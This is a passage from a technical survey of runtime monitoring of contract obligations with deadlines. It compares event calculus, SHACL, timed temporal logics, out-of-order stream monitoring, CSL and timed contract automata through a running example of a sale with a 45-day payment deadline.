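The list that the rule uses on day 46 is also one cycle old. This does not affect whether the buyer was in time, because a payment on day 46 would be too late anyway. Fornara and Colombetti mention a small side effect, which is that when the buyer pays, the commitment counts as both pending and fulfilled until the cycle ends.

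They say a class can be closed safely, with no conclusion ever having to be withdrawn, under two conditions. Nothing may leave the class after entering it, and the program must have complete knowledge of the class's members up to the present. The second condition is close to the one missing from Custard's definition of expansion. Fornara's later chapter is more explicit and assumes that nobody can add an event with a past date.

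If that assumption fails, the effect depends on how the program dates events. The printed procedure gives each event the time of the cycle that processes it, so a payment made on day 44 that reaches the program on day 47 counts as a payment on day 47, and the buyer stays in violation. If the program instead entered the true date, the printed rules would make the same statement both true and false, which the description forbids. A reasoner cannot draw useful conclusions from contradictory data, so a single payment reported late could disable the monitor for every contract in the same store.

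### Rules that create instances and close the world

OWL's rules also limit monitoring because they cannot create new individuals. If a clause comes into force for a new order, something else has to create the obligation instance. In Fornara's 2011 chapter, an external program has to copy an obligation each time it becomes active so that the monitor can track each case separately.

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, deal with both limitations by using an OWL reasoner to classify events and a separate engine to run production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Production rules can create new instances, and they treat a condition such as "not fulfilled" as met if there is no record of fulfilment. Whenever new events arrive, the reasoner runs first, and then the rule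 engine works on the result.

Their main example is a rule for drivers in Milan. Anyone who enters the limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. has to pay €6 within 24 hours. The designer writes this as a pair of nested rules, and a fixed procedure translates it into three production rules:

- When a vehicle enters during those hours, create an obligation for its owner, with a deadline 24 hours later.
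- If a matching payment occurs before the deadline, record that the owner has fulfilled the obligation.
- If the deadline arrives and the obligation is not fulfilled, record that the owner has violated it.

If a car enters at 10 a.m. on Monday and nobody pays, the third rule takes effect at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. This rule comes from an "else" branch in the designer's text. The designer states what follows if the action occurs in time and what follows if it does not, without labelling the norm as an obligation or a prohibition. For a prohibition, the two outcomes are reversed. For example, a library that may not lend a DVD for two years after its release violates the norm if it lends the DVD during that time, and complies if it does not.

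Exceptions are separate rules with a higher priority, so nobody has to edit the original norm to add one. An exception for ambulances, for example, prevents the first Milan rule from creating an obligation.

The printed version of the Milan norm also specifies who has to pay. Anyone can make the payment, and it counts as the vehicle owner's. This works for a driver who has borrowed a car, but it conflicts with the paper's statement that the person who performs the action is the debtor.

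Fornara and colleagues argue that their division is clearer than a Java program that closes classes, because the production rules specify when a missing record counts as a violation. Their approach still depends on complete records, and they assume that a monitor receives only events that happen at the current time. They tested it with a prototype, translating the norms into production rules by hand, and report no speed measurements.

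### When the stored states disagree

Custard and Hercule store only events, so no stored verdict can conflict with the events. Many contract systems store the status of each contract and obligation, and these statuses can contradict one another.

David, Ahmeti and colleagues (2025), in *A SHACL-based Data Consistency Solution for Contract Compliance Verification (Extended Paper)*, work on this problem in a tool for managing data-sharing contracts under European privacy law. They use SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a standard for checking whether data has a required form. Unlike an OWL reasoner, a SHACL checker judges the data as it stands, so it reports a missing status as an error. Their checks include the following:

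- Each contract has exactly one status, which is pending, fulfilled or violated.
- Each obligation has exactly one end date, no later than the end date of its contract.
- If any obligation in a contract is violated, the contract is violated.

None of these consistency checks can detect a missed deadline, because they only test whether the recorded states agree with one another. If the buyer has not paid by day 45 and the entry still reads "pending", the data passes all three. The tool does flag overdue obligations to its users, but not through these checks.

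When the data fails a check, a second program proposes the smallest set of changes that would fix it, but these can be the wrong changes for a monitor. In one example, the data lists a contract as fulfilled although one of its obligations is violated. The smallest repairs would erase the breach, either by deleting the obligation's "violated" state or by disconnecting the obligation from the contract. David and colleagues therefore add repair strategies, which restrict or rank the possible changes. In this example, the strategy forbids both changes, so the program changes the contract's status to "violated".

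If a contract has several statuses, the strategy keeps "violated" over "fulfilled" and "fulfilled" over "pending". This is reasonable when someone forgot to remove an old status, but it would also keep a violation that someone entered by mistake.

The strategy for end dates is more questionable. If an obligation has two end dates, both within the contract's term, the program proposes keeping the later one. In the example, the dates are 7 September 2020 and 7 September 2021. If the parties had agreed on the earlier date, keeping the later one would make a debtor who performed in March 2021 appear punctual instead of late. The data doesn't show which date is right, so somebody has to check the contract.

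David and colleagues tested the repairs on 200 datasets with up to 3,000 artificial inconsistencies each. They made the datasets by adding random statuses and dates to 19 contracts and 21 obligations. Every test ended with consistent data and a single proposed repair, and even the largest took less than a minute. The tests measured consistency, and David and colleagues leave for future work how often an expert would choose the same repair.

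## Clocks, late records and the moment a verdict is safe

The monitors described so far must receive a signal when a deadline arrives, and every earlier event must be on record by then. Their rules cannot guarantee either condition. If either fails, a monitor with correct rules can report the wrong verdict or none.

### Verdicts on an unfinished history

On day 30 of the sale the buyer has not paid, but may still pay in time. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, proposed three truth values for such partial observations: true, false and inconclusive. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, apply the idea to events with timestamps. Their monitor takes the record so far and the current time, and considers every way in which the record could continue from that time:

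- If every continuation satisfies the property, the verdict is "true".
- If no continuation satisfies it, the verdict is "false".
- Otherwise the property is undecided.

As long as the record is complete, no later event can overturn a verdict of "true" or "false". For the duty to pay, the definition gives these results:

| Record so far | "Pay by day 45" | "Pay eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30, no payment | Undecided | Undecided |
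| Day 40, payment on record | True | True |
| Day 46, no payment | False | Undecided |
| Day 400, no payment | False | Undecided |

A monitor cannot conclude that "pay eventually" has been violated while the log is still growing. But if the buyer's company has closed and its accounts are final, an auditor can read the whole log and conclude that the payment never came.

To write the first duty as a formula, one needs a time limit on "eventually". Metric temporal logic (MTL) provides this by attaching an interval to each temporal operator. It uses the F and G of CTL without the quantifiers over paths, since a log records only one path. If time is measured in days, F with the interval [0, 30] means "at some point within the next 30 days". The payment clause is then:

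G(accepted → F[0,30] paid)

The formula requires a payment within 30 days whenever a delivery counts as accepted. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) studies which formulas of this kind a monitor can decide. It shows that a monitor can confirm "b eventually happens" but cannot refute it, whereas it can both confirm and refute "b happens between time 5 and time 8".

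Their results also imply that the payment clause as a whole, unlike a single payment duty, cannot be confirmed while further deliveries remain possible, although one missed deadline refutes it. Without the 30-day limit, a monitor could neither confirm nor refute the clause, because any unpaid order might still be paid and a new unpaid order might follow any payment. This is a good reason to give verdicts on obligation instances, since a supplier would learn little from a monitor that reported "undecided" about the whole clause for years.

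An early confirmation is safe only if the formula expresses what the drafter meant. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a coast guard in which exactly one member has to intercept an unauthorized boat. If this is written in the obvious way, as a duty to reach a state with exactly one interceptor, the duty is fulfilled as soon as a drone starts intercepting, even if a helicopter joins it later. Similarly, the first payment would fulfill a duty to make "exactly one payment by day 45", even if the buyer then paid again by mistake. The paper's solution is to combine the duty to intercept with a prohibition on having more than one interceptor.

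### When nothing arrives

MonPoly, one of the tools Grosen and colleagues compare with their own, checks formulas in a version of MTL that can also match data such as order numbers. According to *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), MonPoly needs its input in time order and reports only after reading a timestamp beyond the formula's time window. Like the Reactive Event Calculus without ticks, it therefore reports a missed deadline only when a later entry arrives, and never reports it if no such entry arrives.

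Amara and colleagues' results also depend on later events. Their monitors receive elapsed time as an input, but this only advances the monitor's clock, and the verdict comes with the next action. Their proofs assume that events continue forever, with timestamps that eventually pass any given date, so there is always a next action. That is reasonable for a busy web server but not for a small supplier whose only customer has stopped replying. The same assumption explains an odd example from Grosen and colleagues, the property "nothing should be observed after an hour". A correct monitor rejects it immediately, before the hour is over, because under this assumption every history contains an event after the hour.

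One remedy is a separate timer for each active instance, as in Farrell and colleagues' tracker. Gasparini and colleagues use this method in còir, a language for norms that apply to groups. In their example, the coast guard must intercept an unauthorized boat within three time steps. If it fails, the violation triggers a second duty to send a report to headquarters within another three steps. The timers also replace an explicit current time, which would grow without limit and give the system infinitely many possible states.

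A finite number of states matters because Gasparini and colleagues also check their norms before the system runs, by exploring every state it can reach. With three coast guard agents, two unauthorized boats and all the norms in force, the check took 25 hours and covered 870,165 states. Shortening both deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 16 minutes and 75,245 states. A monitor does not need this search at run time, since it follows only the history that occurs.

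A monitor can also need only one alarm at a time. *Temporal Runtime Verification using Monadic Difference Logic* (2007) describes a program that calculates the earliest time a property will fail if nothing changes, then waits for that time or the next event, whichever comes first. With 10,000 unpaid invoices, the program would need an alarm only for the earliest deadline, and could set the next one when that alarm went off or an event arrived.

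Periodic ticks are simpler, but they delay a verdict by up to one interval, and in the Reactive Event Calculus a late tick could change the result. The remaining option is to supply the current time whenever someone requests a verdict, as Custard's queries and Grosen and colleagues' monitor do. This needs no new event, but there is no verdict until someone requests one.

The parties may also disagree about the time. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* that computers in a distributed system often keep their own clocks, which can make it impossible to establish the order of events on different machines. Suppose the buyer's computer sends a rejection at 23:58 on day 15, and the supplier's computer, whose clock is five minutes ahead, records it at 00:03 on day 16. The rejection is valid by the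 buyer's clock but late by the supplier's, in which case the buyer owes the price. A contract with automatic deadlines should therefore specify which clock counts.

### Deadlines on a blockchain

A contract program on a blockchain such as Ethereum cannot set a timer, because it runs only when a transaction calls it. Many computers run the same program and must all get the same result, so it uses the timestamp of the block that contains the transaction rather than a machine's own clock.

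When day 45 ends without a payment, no transaction arrives, so no code runs. Somebody has to send a transaction afterwards and pay the fee. The sender is usually the party who gains from the violation, or a paid service that sends such calls.

A status stored on the blockchain can be out of date. If the buyer pays late, on day 50, and nobody has called the program since day 45, the duty to pay is still marked "active". A program that relied on this status would accept the payment as on time. The function that receives payments should compare the block's timestamp with the deadline.

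Anyone can detect the missed deadline by reading the stored date, without sending a transaction. A transaction is needed only for consequences that change the blockchain, such as releasing the buyer's deposit to the supplier.

### Requirements for norms in real time

A monitor's timers implement assumptions about how obligations begin, persist and end. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) sets out ten constraints that such assumptions should satisfy. It represents a norm as a trigger, a condition to achieve and the time allowed, such as (accepted, paid, 30 days). At each step in a history, either the state changes or the clock advances, but never both. The clock must eventually pass every date so that every deadline arrives.

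The other constraints determine which obligations and violations hold at each step. In outline, they are:

- A triggered norm creates an obligation, whose deadline is the current time plus the time allowed. It does not do so if the condition already holds or if another norm prevents it.
- An obligation ends when someone achieves its condition or when another norm cancels it. The drafter can also specify that it ends once its deadline has passed.
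- Obligations do not appear or disappear for any other reason.
- If an obligation is still in force when the clock passes its deadline, there is a violation, which stays on record.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk focus on what happens when a norm is triggered repeatedly. If people must leave a building within 10 minutes of an alarm, the deadline should not move while the alarm keeps ringing. But if a loudspeaker announcement gives everyone 10 minutes to leave and is repeated two minutes later, the deadline arguably becomes two minutes later. In their terms, the first alarm "blocks" later applications of the norm, whereas the second announcement "cancels" the earlier obligation. A contract that counts 30 days from an invoice has the same ambiguity if the supplier sends the invoice again on day 20. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also forbid endless chains of postponements, because the deadline would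 then never arrive.

Their main theorem is that, under each of several combinations of these constraints, every history has exactly one correct assignment of active obligations to its steps. Two monitors that satisfy the same combination therefore always identify the same obligations as active. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also show that an obligation that nobody ever fulfils will eventually be violated if norms can cancel only their own earlier applications. They outline the proofs and leave the design of a monitoring algorithm for later work.

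The theorem does not cover violations. The constraint on violations requires one whenever an obligation remains in force past its deadline, but as printed it does not forbid them in other cases, so a monitor that reported a breach by a punctual buyer would still satisfy it. Dignum and colleagues' first definition of a deadline had the same weakness, and the repair is similar. The constraint should also allow a violation only if an obligation has remained in force past its deadline.

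A single act can also wrongly fulfil several instances of the same duty. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a person who receives two €50 fines within two weeks, and they distinguish the two obligations by deadline. However, their rule for fulfilment ends every obligation whose condition holds, whatever its deadline, so if the condition for both is "pay €50", one payment clears both fines. To prevent this, the drafter has to include something like the fine's number in the condition, much as the mail service's tracker numbers its bills.

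Their framework also allows for some delay in detecting violations. If the clock advances in large steps, a deadline can pass well before the next step reveals the violation. They suggest making the longest step equal to the interval between the monitor's checks, so a supplier that reviews its accounts weekly may learn of a missed deadline up to a week late.

### An act exactly at the deadline

Published definitions disagree about an act that happens at the same time as the deadline.

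| Approach | Act exactly at the deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| O(ρ ≤ δ) (Dignum and colleagues) | In time | There is a violation only if ρ has not held up to and including the deadline step |
| Hindriks and van Riemsdijk | In time | The violation starts only when the clock has passed the deadline |
| Custard (Chopra and Singh) | Late | A time window excludes its upper end |
| còir (Gasparini and colleagues) | In time | The monitor removes fulfilled instances before it checks for violations |

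The result for còir depends on the order of its stages. At each step, the monitor first removes instances that have been fulfilled or whose expiration condition holds, then looks for violations, and finally creates new instances. If a helicopter reaches the boat just as the timer runs out, the monitor treats the duty as fulfilled, but it would report a violation if it looked for violations before removing fulfilled instances.

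In continuous time these conventions differ by a single instant, which will rarely matter. The difference matters more if the log records only dates. An upper limit of "45" allows payment on day 45 under the first definition but not in Custard. Anyone who moves a contract between systems should therefore test a payment on the last permitted day.

Imprecise timestamps cause a related problem. Suppose the deadline is noon and the bank records only that the buyer paid between 11:30 and 12:30. The payment could have been on time or late, so a cautious monitor would leave the verdict undecided until better information arrived. Grosen and colleagues show that their method can be adapted to timestamps of limited precision, but it would still need that information to settle this case. Contracts can reduce the problem by setting deadlines at the end of a day, when fewer people are making payments.

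### A payment logged three days late

In the previous section's example, a payment is made on day 44, but its record reaches the supplier only on day 47. Suppose the record gives the correct payment date. The monitor's deadline timer goes off at the end of day 45, when no payment is on record.

If the monitor gives an immediate and final verdict, it reports a violation at the end of day 45, and the record that arrives on day 47 cannot change that verdict. The supplier learns of real breaches immediately, but a buyer who met the deadline is recorded as in breach and may owe a late fee or lose the contract.

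A waiting period avoids this mistake if the supplier knows how late records can be. If the bank always delivers them within three days, the record of any punctual payment will arrive by the end of day 48. The monitor can leave the duty undecided until then and still date any violation to the end of day 45. In this case it reports the duty as fulfilled on day 47. Waiting also supplies the condition missing from Custard's stability theorem, as long as the three-day limit holds. However, the supplier learns of every genuine breach three days late. If the bank occasionally takes five days, the monitor will still report some punctual buyers as late.

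The limits on delay can also help when a record has no payment date. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) uses the rule that a monitor should give a verdict only if it holds for every history that could have produced the observations. If the bank's records take two to four days to arrive, a record that arrives on day 47 must be for a payment made between day 43 and day 45, so the buyer met the day-45 deadline. If they take one to four days, the buyer might have paid on day 46, and the verdict is undecided. The monitor can still report which delays would fit each outcome, in this case that the payment was on time if the record took at least two days to arrive.

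Basin and colleagues have the monitor track gaps in its record instead of waiting for a fixed period. The record starts as a single gap covering all of time. Each message reports an event at a particular time and splits the gap there. The monitor can close a gap when there is proof that nothing happened during that period, for instance because the bank numbers its messages and none is missing. If messages 101 and 103 have arrived but 102 has not, the missing number is evidence that a record is still on its way.

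In the sale, on day 46 the period before the deadline still contains a gap, so the duty to pay is undecided. A record that arrives on day 47 shows a payment on day 44, which fulfills the duty even if other gaps remain, since one payment is enough. To report a violation, the monitor would have to close every gap between acceptance and the deadline. It would also need a message with a timestamp after the deadline, because the last gap always extends indefinitely. The bank could provide this by sending regular messages saying that there is nothing to report.

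Basin and colleagues prove that closing a gap never overturns a verdict of "true" or "false". But a permanently lost message can leave a duty undecided for ever. Their prototype processed hundreds of events per second when messages arrived out of order, which is enough for invoices but perhaps too slow for a large web service. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) presents a later version of the approach, and Klaedtke (2024) describes POLÍMON, a tool for it.

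The supplier could also accept revisable verdicts. The monitor would report a violation at the end of day 45 and change it to "fulfilled" on day 47. It would then have to insert the payment at day 44 and recompute everything that followed, including any late fee the violation triggered. A fee is easy to cancel in a database, but correcting the verdict will not recover the goods if the supplier ended the contract on day 46 and sold the buyer's next delivery to someone else.

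| Policy | Report on day 46 | Report on day 47 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and final | Violated | Violated | A punctual buyer stays in breach on record |
| Three-day wait | Undecided | Fulfilled | Genuine breaches are reported three days late |
| Tracking gaps | Undecided | Fulfilled | A lost message can prevent any verdict |
| Revisable | Violated | Fulfilled | Someone has to undo the consequences |

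A supplier can use different policies for different consequences. It could send a reminder on day 46, since a mistaken reminder does little harm, and wait until the end of day 48 before charging a fee or ending the contract.

All of this assumes that the late record has not been falsified. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems reason about time, notes that formal methods exist for monitoring with incomplete observations, but two of them have not been evaluated on manipulated audit data. A buyer who could alter the log might pay on day 47 and enter the date as day 44. With a three-day wait, the buyer would have to make the false entry by the end of day 48, but with revisable verdicts it could still work months later.

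## Deadlines in formal contract languages

The event calculus rules for the sale formed a flat list. Conditions and timers determined the order of the duties, and somebody had to write each of them by hand, as in ecXML. A formal contract language builds these connections into its grammar. It has a few basic clauses, such as "this party must do this by then", and operators that join clauses into larger ones:

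- **Sequence:** the supplier delivers, and then the buyer pays.
- **Conjunction:** the buyer pays and also returns the crates.
- **Choice:** the supplier repairs faulty goods or refunds the price.
- **Reparation:** the buyer pays on time or, failing that, pays with interest.

The language's semantics defines the meaning of a combined clause from the meanings of its parts, so a program can derive a monitor from the text of the contract.

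Early contract languages often lacked a complete formal semantics. Hvitved compared eight approaches against 16 requirements in *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*, and Mathur (2019) reprints the results in *Literature Review*. Seven of the eight approaches supported run-time monitoring, but only two had a complete formal semantics, and only two addressed who is to blame for a breach, both partially. Hvitved also examined 14 commercial contract-management products and found no evidence that any of them used a dedicated contract language.

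### Verdicts that name a party

Hvitved's own model makes blame part of the verdict. He developed it with Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu, and it also appeared as a journal article, *A trace-based model for multiparty contracts* (Hvitved, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2012). A contract in this model is a function that takes a trace σ, the complete record of events with their times, and returns a verdict. The verdict is either that everyone conformed or a pair (τ, B), where τ is the time of the breach and B is the set of parties to blame. The duty to pay in the sale is the following function:

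c(σ) = "conforms" if σ contains the payment on or before day 45

c(σ) = (day 45, {buyer}) otherwise

A breach at time τ can depend only on what has and has not happened up to τ. Hvitved points out that every obligation must therefore have a deadline, so the model cannot express the mail provider's duty to restore service "as soon as possible".

Hvitved uses "breach" only for a failure from which the contract cannot recover. If the contract lets a late buyer pay interest instead, missing the day-45 deadline is not a breach. In the four-state lifecycle, however, the duty to pay by day 45 is violated.

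When two clauses apply together, the earliest breach determines the verdict. Suppose the supplier must deliver by day 10 and the buyer must pay a deposit by the same day. If neither performs, the verdict is a breach by both. If the deposit is instead due on day 12, the verdict is a breach by the supplier alone, because it was settled on day 10. A drafter who wants the contract to continue after a late delivery must specify in the contract what happens when delivery is late.

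When a party can choose between two clauses and breaches both, the later breach determines the verdict, because one option was still open until then. This rule works only if the same party is responsible for both options. Suppose a contract requires that either the supplier delivers or an insurer compensates the buyer by day 10, and neither happens. Hvitved finds it unacceptable to blame both or neither, so his language rejects any choice in which more than one party could be at fault. Xu (2004) had already studied how to find the parties responsible for violating a multi-party contract, but according to Hvitved, that work assigns blame afterwards, from a set of unfulfilled commitments, and not while the contract is running.

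A monitor for such a contract can give both final verdicts and potential verdicts, which will apply if no further events occur. In Hvitved's main example, a seller must deliver a printer by 1 January 2011. The buyer must pay half of the €200 price on receipt and the other half within 30 days. A buyer who misses the second payment has 14 more days to make it with a 10% fine.

| Events so far | Monitor's output |
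|---|---|
| None | Potential: seller in breach on 1 January |
| Delivery on 1 January | Potential: buyer in breach on 1 January |
| The same, and the first half paid on 1 January | Potential: buyer in breach on 14 February |
| The same, and the second half paid on 10 January | Final: everyone conforms |
| Delivery on 2 January instead | Final: seller in breach on 1 January |

A potential verdict could serve as a reminder, since it gives a date and a name before anything has gone wrong, but the date is not always the next deadline. After the buyer pays the first half, their next deadline is 31 January, but the monitor's output omits that date because missing it incurs only the fine.

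The definition also does not use the current time, so if the seller never delivers and no other event arrives, the verdict on 2 January is still only potential.

### The sale in CSL

The model is cumbersome to write in directly, so Hvitved and his co-authors also define a contract specification language, CSL. An obligation in CSL has the form:

```
<party> Action(details) where condition
        due after n1 within n2
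        then next clause
```

The party must ensure that the action takes place in a window that opens after n1 units of time and lasts for n2 units. "Within 30 days" is written `due within 30D`. The count starts from the event that brought the clause into force.

The responsible party does not have to perform the action in person. If the condition says only that the supplier receives £500, a transfer from the buyer's parent company fulfils the duty. If it also names the buyer as the sender, the parent company's transfer does not fulfil it. The drafter can thus decide in each clause whether the responsible party must act in person, which the logics of obligation settled by the choice of operator.

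An optional keyword, `remaining`, stores the time left before the deadline when the action takes place, which is useful for recurring duties. If each rent payment is due within a month of the previous one, a tenant who pays ten days early also moves the next deadline ten days earlier. The drafter can use the stored value to start the next period at the old deadline instead.

When a party may act but has no duty to, CSL uses an `if` clause that names no responsible party. The contract continues with the `then` part if the action happens in time and with the `else` part if the deadline passes. The buyer's power to reject the goods can be written this way. The sale below has one reparation, which gives a late buyer 10 more days to pay the £500 price with 5% interest. For brevity, the example leaves out the conditions that identify senders and recipients.

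```
<supplier> Delivery due within 10D then
  if Rejection due within 7D
  then fulfilment
  else    <buyer> Payment(a) where a = 500 due within 30D
       or <buyer> Payment(a) where a = 525 due within 10D after 30D
```

`fulfilment` means a contract with no obligations left. If the buyer stays silent, the `else` part, which contains the duty to pay, applies.

### Rewriting the duty to pay

A CSL monitor does not need a separate list of active obligations. After each event it replaces the contract with whatever remains of it, an approach that Hvitved and his co-authors adapted from earlier work by Andersen and colleagues. An event can affect an obligation in three ways:

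- If the event satisfies the condition within the window, the clause after `then` replaces the obligation.
- If the event comes after the deadline, a breach by the responsible party replaces the obligation.
- Otherwise the obligation stays, with less time left.

Applied to the last two lines of the sale, from the acceptance on day 15, these rules give the following steps.

| Day | Event | What remains of the contract |
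|---|---|---|
| 15 | The goods count as accepted | Pay £500 within 30 days, or pay £525 within 10 days after 30 days |
| 20 | The buyer returns some crates | Pay £500 within 25 days, or pay £525 within 10 days after 25 days |
| 48 | The supplier sends a reminder | Pay £525 within 7 days |
| 50 | The buyer pays £525 | Fulfilment |

On day 48, the first option turns into a breach by the buyer because its deadline passed on day 45. Since `or` requires only one option to succeed, the contract continues with the other, whose window runs until day 55. If the buyer still does not pay, the first event after day 55 turns this option into a breach too. The breach is dated day 55 and attributed to the buyer.

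The rules apply only when an event arrives, so without a timer event the stored text still offers the £500 option on day 46.

The remaining terms always form a contract in the same language. Either party can read it to see what is still owed, and any program that analyses a new contract can also analyse a half-finished one. But this contract does not keep a history. From day 48 the text no longer shows that the buyer missed a deadline, and on day 50 it is the same as if the buyer had paid on day 20. A supplier who wants to know about late payments also has to keep the log.

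The clause also gives the buyer no credit for a partial late payment. If the buyer pays £500 on day 50 but forgets the interest, the payment has no effect because no remaining option is for £500, and the buyer still has to pay the full £525 by day 55. A drafter could avoid this by requiring £500 and £25 as separate payments joined by `and`.

In Hvitved's model, a clause joined to itself by "and" is equivalent to the clause alone. If the buyer owes £100 for each of two deliveries and the two payment clauses are identical, a single payment of £100 therefore fulfils both. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's rules had the same problem with fines, and the solution in both cases is to include an invoice number in the condition.

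Writing a contract in CSL can expose gaps in the original wording. The printer contract does not specify whether the 10% fine applies to the whole price or to the late half, but the CSL version must specify one, and it applies the fine to the late half. The formal version can also have odd consequences. If the buyer returns the printer within 14 days, the seller must repay the full €200, but the buyer still has to pay the second half. A buyer who has paid €100 and returns the printer on day 10 should therefore receive €200 and must then pay another €100 to avoid a breach. The sums balance, but few buyers would expect to pay for a printer they had already returned.

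Hvitved illustrates CSL with contracts from several domains and uses it in a small system for running a company's accounts and orders. These examples show that CSL can express such contracts, but they do not test it on a large collection of real ones.

### Automata with clocks

Another family of languages represents a deadline as a limit on a clock. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions, with one or more clocks that run at the same speed. A transition can reset a clock or require it to have reached a certain value. A state can limit how long the automaton stays in it.

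For the duty to pay, the automaton enters a waiting state on day 15 with its clock at zero and can stay there only until the clock reaches 30. A payment moves it to a state where the duty is fulfilled. Without a payment, the limit forces it to take another transition, which leads to the reparation. Because the model includes the passage of time, it can register a missed deadline without an unrelated event arriving. A program that follows the automaton at run time still needs a real clock.

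C-O Diagrams are a graphical language that researchers translate into such automata. Each clause is a box with the party responsible, the required action, a time interval, any conditions for the clause to apply and a reference to a reparation. Camilleri and Schneider (2017), in *Modelling and Analysis of Normative Documents*, also give the boxes a written form. In slightly simplified notation, the duty to pay becomes:

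```
pay:   buyer, if accepted, interval <-, 30>, O(pay £500), #late
late:  buyer,              interval <-, 10>, O(pay £525), ⊥
```

O marks an obligation, and `#late` refers to the second clause, which is the reparation for the first. The symbol ⊥ means that nothing can repair a failure to pay the £525. Its opposite, ⊤, means that a failure needs no repair. The contract then continues, but other clauses can still check whether the violation occurred.

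The notation separates the interval for performing a duty from the conditions that create it. "If the goods are accepted before day 20, the buyer must pay" and "if the goods are accepted, the buyer must pay within 20 days" both contain a time limit, but the first creates no duty if the goods are accepted on or after day 20. An earlier version of the language could not express this difference.

The 10 days for the reparation should begin when the first deadline expires, as they do in the automata. Camilleri and Schneider also define separately which traces respect a contract, and they sketch a proof that the two definitions agree. But as printed, the rules for traces start the reparation's clock on day 15, together with the original duty, so the 10 days would end on day 25, long before the reparation could apply. A drafter could work around this by adding a condition that the reparation starts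 only when 30 days have passed.

As in the CSL model, the rules for traces allow one event to fulfil more than one clause, so one payment can satisfy two identical duties. This version of C-O Diagrams has no repeating clauses, because they proved hard to define clearly, so a lease would need a separate clause for each month's rent.

### What the checks cost

Camilleri and Schneider use their automata for design-time checks, not for monitoring. Their case study is a six-page service level agreement with 59 clauses from the hosting company LeaseWeb. They modelled one chapter, abridged to four clauses. The company must respond to a support request within 24 or 4 hours, depending on the customer's plan; otherwise, the customer is eligible for credit.

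Even this excerpt produced a network of 33 automata with 28 clocks. The program Uppaal, which checks such networks, took 26 to 45 minutes to verify each of four properties and used up to about 7 gigabytes of memory. When Camilleri and Schneider switched off two clauses that did not affect the properties, leaving 27 automata, each check took at most 22 seconds.

| | Full model | Two clauses switched off |
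|---|---|---|
| Automata | 33 | 27 |
| States explored | 87 to 119 million | 770,000 |
| Time for each property | 26 to 45 minutes | 10 to 22 seconds |

The full agreement is many times longer, so analysing it would probably require an automatic way to remove irrelevant clauses. Camilleri and Schneider removed them by hand.

A simpler search, which only reads the clauses and takes almost no time, found four obligations without a deadline. One was the company's duty to give the credit, so a monitor could never report that duty as violated. This search seems worth running on any contract before building a monitor for it.

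One of the slower checks also found a mistake in the model, which allowed a customer to complete a support request without giving contact details. The agreement does not allow this. The modellers had marked the duty to provide the details with ⊤, so failing to perform it had no consequences. Replacing ⊤ with ⊥ fixed the problem. A monitor generated from the faulty model would have accepted requests without contact details.

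Chircop, Pace and Schneider, in *An Automata-Based Formalism for Normative Documents with Real-Time*, propose timed contract automata as a more operational counterpart to real-time logics of obligation, better suited to automated analysis and monitoring. Clauses can also conflict, and Azzopardi and Pace (2024), in *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata*, present an algorithm that looks for conflicts in these automata.

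Deadlines make conflicts harder to define. Suppose the buyer must pay between day 15 and day 45, but a court order forbids all payments from day 20 to day 50. Although the two rules overlap for most of the payment period, a buyer who pays on day 18 complies with both. Once the ban starts on day 20, a buyer who has not yet paid cannot meet the deadline without breaking the court order. A monitor that reported a violation on day 45 would be correct, but a warning on day 19 would help the buyer more. Azzopardi and Pace illustrate their algorithm on one case study and prove that it is sound but not complete, so its results are correct but it cannot settle every case.

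### Reparations that someone else owes

In the sale, the buyer both misses the payment and owes the interest. Blame is less clear if one party has to repair another's failure. Díaz, Llana and colleagues (2012), in *Conformance Verification of Normative Specifications using C-O Diagrams*, describe an online auction in which the winning bidder has three days to pay and the seller then has 14 days to send the item. If the item does not arrive, the auction service has seven days to refund the buyer, and it may penalize the seller.

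Díaz and colleagues label each state of their automata with the clauses violated there, but they are inconsistent about the case where the seller sends nothing and the service refunds nothing. They give the violated clause as the service's duty to refund in the text, but as the seller's duty to ship in their table of examples.

CSL requires the drafter to decide who can be in breach after a missed shipment. It does not allow an `or` between the shipment and the refund, because two different parties would be responsible. The drafter could write the shipment as an `if` clause whose `else` part requires the refund, but then only the service could be in breach, seven days after the missed shipment. To hold the seller responsible as well, the drafter would have to add an obligation on the seller to the `else` part, such as paying the service's costs.

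A party's failure can also be the other party's fault, for instance if the supplier closes the account the buyer has to pay into. None of the payment clauses above covers this. *A timed contract calculus* (2017) labels each duty with the party involved and treats the interaction between parties as an important part of the contract. Its case study is a contract between an airline and a passenger boarding a plane.

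### Nested reparations

A reparation can have a reparation of its own. Hvitved describes a logic by Governatori that writes such a chain with the symbol ⊗:

deliver ⊗ pay a penalty ⊗ pay a large penalty

The seller must deliver. A seller who doesn't must pay a penalty, and one who doesn't pay it must pay a large penalty. The logic can assemble these chains from separate clauses. If one clause contains "deliver ⊗ pay a penalty" and another requires a seller who has done neither to pay the large penalty, a program merges them into the chain above. The program keeps merging clauses and removing redundant ones until nothing changes. This gives every contract a unique normal form, so the program can check whether two differently worded contracts are equivalent.

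For a monitor, each link in the chain is a separate obligation instance, like the late fee in the four-state lifecycle.

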